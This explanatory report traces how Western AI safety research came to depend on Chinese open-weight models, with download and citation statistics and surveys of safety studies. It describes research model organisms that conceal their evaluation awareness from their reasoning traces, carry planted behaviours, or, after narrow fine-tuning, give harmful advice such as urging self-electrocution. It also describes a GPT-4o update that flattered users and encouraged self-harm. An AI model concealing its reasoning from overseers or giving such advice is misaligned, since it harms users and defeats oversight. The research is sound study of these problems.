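# How Western AI safety research came to rely on Chinese open-weight models

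## What are open weights, and why does safety research need them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its abilities depend almost entirely on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The weights and the model's code are enough to run it. Many companies keep their weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A model family is a developer's set of related models of several sizes, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3.

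AI safety researchers study how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways and how to prevent it. Some of this work needs only a chat window, but much of the rest, especially interpretability (the study of the computation inside a model), needs the model's weights. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can study their employers' weights, but most researchers at universities, non-profits and government institutes cannot, so they use weights they can download. Since 2025 the weights they use most have been Chinese, chiefly those of the technology company Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and the start-up DeepSeek. In the wider market, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

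### How a model is made

OLMo 3 7B is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because the Allen Institute for AI, the Seattle non-profit that developed it, published every stage of its development. The "7B" stands for seven billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a single graphics processor.

Training starts with pretraining, in which software feeds the model text and compares its prediction for each next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual next token. The software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes repeating this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's mathematics, code and general knowledge. A final 50 billion tokens, including many from long documents,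 let the model handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens.

The product at this point is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. It has not yet had the later training that makes a model follow instructions or decline requests. A base model may still have seen some instructions, however, because developers can include them earlier. Ettinger and colleagues mixed some into midtraining, along with worked reasoning.

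That later training is called post-training, and for OLMo 3 it has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. The last step, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, doesn't require anyone to write out correct solutions. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

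The institute made several versions from the same base model. OLMo 3 Think writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. OLMo 3 Instruct answers directly. For RL-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model so that others could study how the pretraining data affect the result. Developers also commonly use post-training to teach a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training.

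The examples for post-training can come from people or from another model. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it can give a model skills or odd habits that its developer never specified.

Pretraining accounts for most of the cost of building a model. For the larger OLMo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues count about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. About 47 of those days went into the base model and nine into post-training. A university group can often afford to fine-tune a small model, which means training finished weights a little further on a modest set of texts. It can rarely afford to pretrain a good one, so it starts with weights that someone else has released.

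### Service, open weights and fully open release

With an online service, the developer keeps the weights, and users send in text through a chat page or a programming interface and get text back. The developer can watch for misuse and can change or withdraw the model at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. This was good for users, but it means that nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat an experiment on the April version.

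A developer that publishes weights gives up this control. OpenAI cannot recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b or stop anyone from altering the copies, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Safety researchers value the freedom to modify models, but it also worries many of them, because thousands of modified open-weight models exist specifically to remove safeguards. The legal terms depend on the licence. Qwen3 came out under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 under the MIT License, and both allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

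A fully open model comes with its training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Many people think only such models should be called "open source", but Meinhardt and colleagues note that they are uncommon. This extra material can matter a great deal for research. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, includes OLMo and the Swiss family Apertus because their training data are known and because checkpoints exist for each stage of post-training. Those checkpoints let researchers see at which stage a behaviour appeared. For Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also in the comparison, researchers have only the models from before and after post-training. For some models, even the base model is unavailable. As of December 2025, Alibaba had not released the base model of Qwen3 32B.

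### What researchers do with the weights

Some questions about a model can't be answered from the text it produces. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether two of Anthropic's models noticed they were being evaluated. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed less often.

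Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these figures as the reason to examine a model's internal state. They needed a model they could inspect and retrain, so they used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning trace. The result is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have an undesirable trait so that they can study that trait. The group then tried three kinds of interpretability tool, but none could reliably predict from the model's internal state whether the sign would appear.

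An earlier experiment, mostly on smaller models, shows the separate operations more clearly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves traces that an investigator can read without seeing the training data.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and several other Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on synthetic documents that presented falsehoods as fact. One set of documents was about cakes and included the advice to bake them at 450 degrees. The team kept the original weights, so it had an unaltered version of each of these model organisms.

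The group then compared the two models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. If h is the original model's activations at some layer and token, and h′ is the fine-tuned model's at the same place, then the difference δ = h′ − h is what fine-tuning changed there. The group computed δ at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text, then averaged it over the samples for each position. The text had nothing to do with cakes. Yet when the group used a tool called Patchscope to turn these averages into words, between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words at the most informative position related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the organism.

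The group also used the averaged δ for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They added a scaled copy of δ at every token as the fine-tuned model wrote, and asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A Gemma 3 1B model trained on the false cake facts began writing a baking method instead. A Qwen2.5 7B model, which an earlier group had trained to prefer cats, offered a "cozy cat coffee".

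To measure how much all this helps, Minder and colleagues had an AI agent running on GPT-5 investigate the fine-tuned models. With the internal evidence and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had only chat access and could ask fifty questions. In relative terms, the gap was wider for specifics, where the agent reached one of the top two grades on a five-point scale in 30% of cases with the internal evidence and 1% with chat alone. This is close to a direct comparison of open weights with an online service. If anything, it favors the service, because the chat-only agent could also question the model as it was before fine-tuning.

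The 91% result does not carry over to ordinary models. Minder and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models again, replacing the part of each activation that lay along δ with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse, while the Qwen and Llama models' predictions on general text improved. The group interpreted this as overfitting, since every training document concerned one subject and a constant push towards that subject therefore helped the model predict them. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale. Ordinary, broad chat training left little or no trace. Many model organisms are therefore easier to interpret than the behaviour they stand in for, which researchers needed access to the weights to discover.

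Others can check such a result because a downloaded file does not change. Of the 33 organisms in the study, 13 came from three earlier projects. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports the same kind of effect with another method. Steering a cake-baking organism made it bring up baking in answers to unrelated prompts. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, rebuilt the cake organism and two others on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that, within each kind of organism, the planted behaviour appeared about equally often. How easily the tools detected it still varied widely with the training method, the behaviour and the underlying model. The behaviour was often harder to detect when the group worked it into OLMo's own preference data instead of adding it afterwards. That test is possible only when the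 developer has published those data. The behaviour was generally much harder still to detect in organisms made by distillation. The group released 61 of its directly trained organisms.

Freezing a version of an open model takes little effort. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists a snapshot hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every open checkpoint in the study, so a later group can confirm that it has the same files. Old versions stay useful for years. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir, two researchers at a university in Lahore, published *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, which describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model from 2024. They fine-tuned the model on harmful advice and traced part of the resulting bad behaviour to a handful of its internal components.

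### The main families

Researchers can have different access to models in the same family. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max and, unlike with earlier Qwen flagships, kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Less than three weeks later it published the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0 (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*). New generations also replace old ones quickly. The last column gives a generation and a date when it was new or in use, so a row dated 2025 describes the family as of that year.

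| Family | Developer | Country | Type of release | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | China | Open weights; flagship Qwen4-Max closed | Qwen4 (December 2026) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China | Open weights | V4 (November 2026) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | China | Open weights | K3.1 (November 2026) |
| GLM | Z.ai | China | Open weights | GLM-4.6 (December 2025) |
| Llama | Meta | United States | Open weights | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
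| Gemma | Google | United States | Open weights | Gemma 3 (March 2025) |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States | Open weights | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | United States | Open weights, with much of the training data | Nemotron 3 (December 2025) |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | United States | Fully open | Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | France | Open weights for many models | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) |

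An experiment's research substrate is the model researchers run it on. Like a laboratory instrument, the model has peculiarities that can affect the results. A confound is a feature of the model that produces or hides an effect that researchers attribute to something else. If most groups use the same model family, they share its confounds, and repeating an experiment on the same weights will reproduce both the finding and any error the confounds caused.

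Safety research relies mainly on models from a few Chinese firms. The consequences depend partly on the weights: what the developers trained the models to say about Chinese politics, how firmly the models refuse harmful requests, and whether anyone has planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The consequences also depend on whether Alibaba and DeepSeek keep publishing models worth studying, and on whether governments let researchers keep using them.

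## How did Chinese model families replace Llama as the default?

Meta's Llama was the usual open-weight model for research in 2023 and 2024. Qwen gradually replaced it between the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and the autumn of 2025, partly because of Meta's own decisions. Llama 4 included no model small enough for most university groups, and Meta then released few open models for more than a year.

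### From Llama 2 to Qwen3

The most detailed record of the change is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which follows about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. It counts downloads and derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. Through most of 2023, people built mainly on the first two generations of Llama and on early models from the French company Mistral, which accounted for 57% of new derivatives that December. Meta took the lead after releasing Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. In August its models were the basis for 44% of new derivatives, its highest share.

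Research papers from the period show the same preference. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that papers on large general-purpose models used Llama more often than any other model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for signs of language model use. Llama appeared in 58.7% of the 2024 papers that used more than one model family.

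Lambert and Brand treat Qwen2.5 as the turning point for derivatives. They say Qwen first became the most common starting point earlier, in June 2024, but attribute most of that month's spike to spam. Meta still led in the second half of the year.

DeepSeek did more to change how people outside China regarded Chinese models. In December 2024 its V3 model overtook America's best open model on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The reasoning model R1 followed in January 2025. Nvidia then suffered the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to a brief by Meinhardt and colleagues for Stanford's AI institute, HAI. They add that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began releasing weights. Few research groups could run R1, which has 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek also released much smaller models distilled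 from it. DeepSeek is still strongest among the largest models, with 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion weights. Qwen leads with 44% below 10 billion, where most academic work happens.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Llama 4 had a poor reception. Meta had entered an unreleased version, tuned for conversation, in the Arena ranking, and the downloadable version did much worse there. Llama 4's size was probably a bigger problem for researchers. Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models, has 109 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 218 gigabytes, far too much for one GPU without heavy compression. Qwen3 came in sizes of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Two other Qwen3 models, with about 30 and 235 billion weights, use only some of their weights for each token.

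Meta's decline was steepest on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of the text handled there by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave them figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. Llama 4 can't fully explain the decline, because Meta's share peaked in January, when DeepSeek released R1, and DeepSeek's two main models had 75.6% of the traffic by June.

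On July 30, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter about what he called personal superintelligence. A year earlier he had argued that open source was the best path for AI, but now he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. At about the same time, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in Lambert and Brand's data. Qwen alone passed Llama in September, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million, and by March 2026 it had almost twice as many, 942.1 million to 476.0 million.

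### What Meta has opened and kept closed in 2026

Meta at first kept its newer models, called Muse, closed. Then on August 10, 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4, it released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion weights, and Meta designed it for programming and for agents that run on the user's own machine, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

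A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on October 15. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) presents the release as a qualified change of direction. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a custom licence with "limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use the model for free. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta keeps its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. A month later, Alibaba similarly kept Qwen4-Max closed and opened a smaller model.

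Muse Glimmer is the more practical of the two for a university group. At two bytes per weight, it needs about 60 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Muse Spark Open would need more than 1.6 terabytes at the same precision. Meta advertises that it can run on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, but only compressed weights would fit. Neither model is a direct successor to the Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights that researchers relied on.

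Early demand for Muse Glimmer was modest. By the end of November 2026 it had 1.25 million downloads, about half as many as Nvidia's similar-sized Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which was released a day after Glimmer. The figures come from Hugging Face's autumn survey of its own site, as summarised in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

### Why researchers changed models

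The large studies of model use count how often researchers choose each model but don't record why, so any explanation has to be based on what each model family offered.

Size is probably the most important factor. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Among mentions of open-weight models whose size they could establish, 44% were of models with seven or eight billion weights. Llama is well represented at that size, but Llama 3 has no text model between 8 and 70 billion. At 14 and 32 billion, the most used models are Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Researchers can test whether an effect grows with model size by repeating an experiment on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, each of which can run on a single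 80-gigabyte GPU. Fine-tuning the larger ones takes more memory.

Alibaba also publishes base models for most of these sizes, so researchers can do their own post-training. This gave Qwen an advantage over OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came only in post-trained form, but not over Llama 3, since Meta published base models too.

Alibaba has released new versions of Qwen often. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, followed by updated models that July, Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8 in August. Dong and colleagues note that reviewers who expect the newest models may reject otherwise sound work, so using a recent model can make a paper easier to publish. A group that stayed with Llama after 2025 had to explain why it was using an old model.

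Popularity also makes a family easier to use. People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a file format for compressed weights, and volunteers convert popular models to it. Users download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, more than five times as often as those of Llama, according to 华尔街见闻. If researchers choose Qwen, someone has probably already adapted the software they need and published results they can compare with their own.

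### How the licences differ

Meta wrote its own licences for Llama. The Llama 3 licence lets most people use and modify the weights for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission, and everyone must follow a list of prohibited uses. The licence also bars using the model's outputs to improve any other language model, which rules out distilling Llama into another family. Meta relaxed this rule in Llama 3.1, allowing people to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute the result, its name must begin with "Llama". To download the official weights from Hugging Face, users must accept the terms and give their contact details.

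Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3 and most of Qwen2.5, is a standard software licence. People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence doesn't limit the number of users or set rules about outputs or model names. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 had stricter terms. Alibaba allowed only non-commercial use of the 3B model, which Haseeb and Tahir studied, and required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get permission for the 72B model.

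The contrast extends beyond these two families. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used the similarly permissive MIT licence, according to Hugging Face figures reported by 华尔街见闻. Only 29% of the comparable American models used either licence, while 41% had custom terms and 30% had no clearly stated licence.

Licences probably contributed less to the change among researchers than among companies. An academic who runs experiments on Llama and publishes a paper will rarely break Meta's terms. The terms matter more to a group that wants to release its modified models or train one model family on another's outputs. Lambert and Brand list a permissive licence among the reasons for Llama 3's success, so people evidently did not mind Meta's conditions much in 2024.

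### What the download figures measure

The number most often quoted for Qwen in 2026 is three billion downloads, which comes from a statement by Alibaba. Fortune (2026) gives it as the total for the previous six months, while eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* and *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describe it as a cumulative total across all platforms.

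Hugging Face's own count, published on August 14, 2026, is lower. It recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen in the first seven months of the year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. These three figures are comparable because they cover the same site and months. Alibaba's figure also includes downloads from other platforms, among them China's ModelScope, so it should not be compared with Hugging Face's figures for Google and Meta.

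In the Hugging Face data, a download is any request for a model's files by a person or a program. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures from Hugging Face for six leading developers up to July 10, 2025. Since then, they have run a program that records every model's running total each day. They removed unusual spikes from the older data but not from the newer data. Chinese models overtook American ones within weeks of this change in method, and Qwen led Llama by only about 0.5% that September, so the exact month of the crossover is uncertain. But the change in method could hardly explain the lead of more than 400 million downloads that Chinese models had by March 2026.

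Automated requests are a bigger problem. Software companies often test their code on a fresh machine after every change, and each test may download the same small model again. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small older model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family, but only 5,156 Hugging Face users had ever liked it. Lambert and Brand exclude such models, but small models still dominate their totals. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

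Other errors make the counts too low. A university can download a model once, keep it on a shared server and use it for years. Many people also get a model's weights from someone other than its developer. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% to 39%, and that many of them compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Downloads of these copies don't count towards the original developer's total. This may lower Llama's count more than Qwen's, because users can avoid Meta's sign-up form by downloading a copy.

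Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with what they call the relative adoption metric. For a model m in size class b, t days after release, it is

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t),

where D is the model's downloads so far and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest total among leading models of the same size class at the same age. A score above 1 therefore means that the model is keeping up with the ten most popular of its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Llama also does better when the comparison is between models of similar size. In May 2026 the most downloaded model between 7 and 9 billion weights was still Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 152.4 million downloads to 133.8 million for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

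Derivatives are somewhat better evidence about research, because making one requires some work on the weights. Lambert and Brand counted the tags in which uploaders can name a parent model, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted for local use. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. In its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in total, 4.7 times as many as of Llama. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. None of these counts separates safety experiments from companies' customer-service models, and researchers who fine-tune a model for a paper may never upload it.

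### What researchers' papers show

To measure scientific use directly, Dunivin searched articles for model names and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin then used trained classifiers to distinguish papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open Chinese model, labelled the training examples. The classifier that detected use was right about 89% of the time. The table gives the share of papers from the first half of 2026 in which the main open-weight families appear.

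| Model family | Papers that use one family | Papers that use several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |

The first column better shows which model researchers choose when they need only one, since papers that compare many models include Qwen almost by default. OpenAI's GPT family was still the most common in both groups, but its share of single-family papers had fallen from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%.

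Meta's models still lead Qwen in Dong and colleagues' totals, with 15,126 papers to 8,788, but those totals cover 2018 to June 2026, including the years when Llama had little competition.

Dunivin's worldwide figures also average over a large difference between researchers with and without links to China. After adjustment for factors such as date and field, 37.1% of the 2026 single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model. Among papers with no observed link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5%, about twice as many, used one from another country. This category is narrower than "Western research", though, because Dunivin also counted a Chinese name for the first or last author as a link to China, and many people with Chinese names work at American and European universities.

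According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from the AI conference NeurIPS and found that Qwen featured in more than 60 by US authors, while Llama was a key element in more than 100 from Chinese institutions.

These studies are weak evidence about AI safety research in particular. Many of Dunivin's single-family papers use a model as a tool, for example to sort text into categories, which a closed model does well. Safety researchers who want to retrain a model or read its activations have to choose an open-weight one, and neither Dunivin nor Dong and colleagues count these researchers separately.

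## Which safety findings rest on Chinese models?

Several well-known findings about how training can make a model misbehave come partly or wholly from experiments on Qwen and DeepSeek models. Nobody seems to have published a count of the models used in safety or interpretability papers, so it is unknown how common this is across the field. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) collected 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models, but compared the models' size and ability, not their developers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists each paper's methods and venue but not the models studied.

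The dependence is fairly recent. In April 2025, *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, included a small Qwen2.5 model alongside Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, and noted that researchers had not yet studied Qwen2.5 extensively. Papers that use open-weight models often use several, with an average of 4.6 in Dong and colleagues' archive of language research. A Chinese model may supply the main evidence, be one of several tested, or stand in for a closed model that outsiders can't inspect.

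### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code containing undisclosed security flaws, then asked it about other subjects. The model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity. A copy trained on secure code did none of this. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

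Outsiders could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service but could not see what had changed inside it. Betley and colleagues also ran the experiment on open-weight models and found the strongest effect among them in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The finding would hold without Qwen, but the Qwen version gave other researchers a misaligned model whose internals they could study.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then made this easier in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In place of code they used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and they produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They also showed how small a change to the weights is enough. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's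 weight matrices, the adapter adds

ΔW = sBA,

where s is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, r, is the adapter's rank. Betley and colleagues used rank 32. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row aᵀ, so for an incoming activation x the adapter adds s(a·x)b. It measures how far x points along one direction and adds a multiple of another. Turner and colleagues found that one such adapter could make a model broadly misaligned, which leaves an investigator with very little to search through.

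Much of the later work on the mechanism uses Qwen alone. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that separate fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct shared a direction in their activations that was associated with misalignment, and that changing activations along it changed the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such fine-tunes also use the same components. In their three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) recurred across fine-tunes trained on different kinds of harmful advice. Activations in those heads could partly replace one another across fine-tunes. This is some evidence of a common mechanism, though only in one Qwen model.

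Two other Qwen-only studies complicate the original finding. One of them, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code in two ways. Training an adapter produced broad misalignment, but full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, did not. If this held for other models, emergent misalignment from insecure code might be a side effect of training with adapters. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both became less aligned after training on the same kind of code through OpenAI's service, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes as full fine-tuning. If this description is right, the Qwen2.5-32B result doesn't carry over to the GPT models.

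*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to study whether misalignment lasts. At first, a small number of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the responses used for training differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the model could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Checking training data matters for any model, but this experiment doesn't show whether a Llama model would be as sensitive.

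### A test on twelve open models

In a much broader test, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families on insecure code, and trained matching copies on secure code. They did this twice for each open model, using different random seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the scores of the secure and insecure copies.

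GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21) showed it on both runs. Llama-3.1-70B and two base models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, had a significant gap on one of the two runs. The other seven models showed no significant effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference mainly to size, because consistent misalignment occurred only above 200 billion weights. But every open model they tested above that size was Chinese. The largest non-Chinese open model they tested was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The only Western model in the upper group was GPT-4o, whose size of 200 billion weights is an outside estimate. Testing a large Llama model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would have helped separate the effect of size from that of model family.

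The group's proposed remedy depends even more on Chinese weights. They saved checkpoints during training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and was no less aligned than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. All five were DeepSeek or Qwen runs. OpenAI's service doesn't offer such checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the group lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

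Differences in training data explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and Turner and colleagues' success on small models. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became significantly misaligned on the same 240 sentences. Medical advice is closer than code to questions about harm, so some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself and not a surprising generalisation. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study by Chua and colleagues, in which Qwen3 32B had a misalignment rate of about 42% after medical training and 0% after insecure code. Small models from several families can therefore become misaligned, but training on insecure code is a weak way to cause this.

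Misalignment rates from different papers are risky to compare, so a Qwen rate from one and a Llama rate from another are poor evidence of a difference between the families. In the usual method, which goes back to Betley and colleagues, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the rate changes with the questions, the judge and these cut-offs, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets using the same procedure and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

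Some groups avoid the problem by testing several model families. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the kinds of data Turner and colleagues used. It found consistent patterns in all three, although Gemma was trained for three passes over the data and the others for one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B, Llama and the fully open OLMo 3. The mix can still favor Qwen, which accounts for four of the six models in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

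Other work uses a Chinese model to check a result from a closed one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless data. The resulting models looked aligned on the standard test but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a programming task. The mixing experiment produced the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, which showed that the effect wasn't limited to GPT models. Without DeepSeek, the main result would have been the same but less general.

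### Persona vectors

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the base model has already learned to imitate malicious characters, and fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent. OpenAI researchers found a feature for such a character inside GPT-4o. A common way to look for character traits in open models comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. Their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

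A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To find it, researchers give the model pairs of opposed instructions. In the pairs used by *Steering at the Source* (2026), for instance, one prompt asks for answers that aim to harm and manipulate people, and its partner asks for kindness and helpfulness. The model answers the same questions under both. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, the persona vector is

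v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).

Researchers can steer the model by adding v to strengthen the trait or subtracting v to weaken it. They can also measure how far the model's activations point along v without steering the model, which gives some warning that the trait is appearing.

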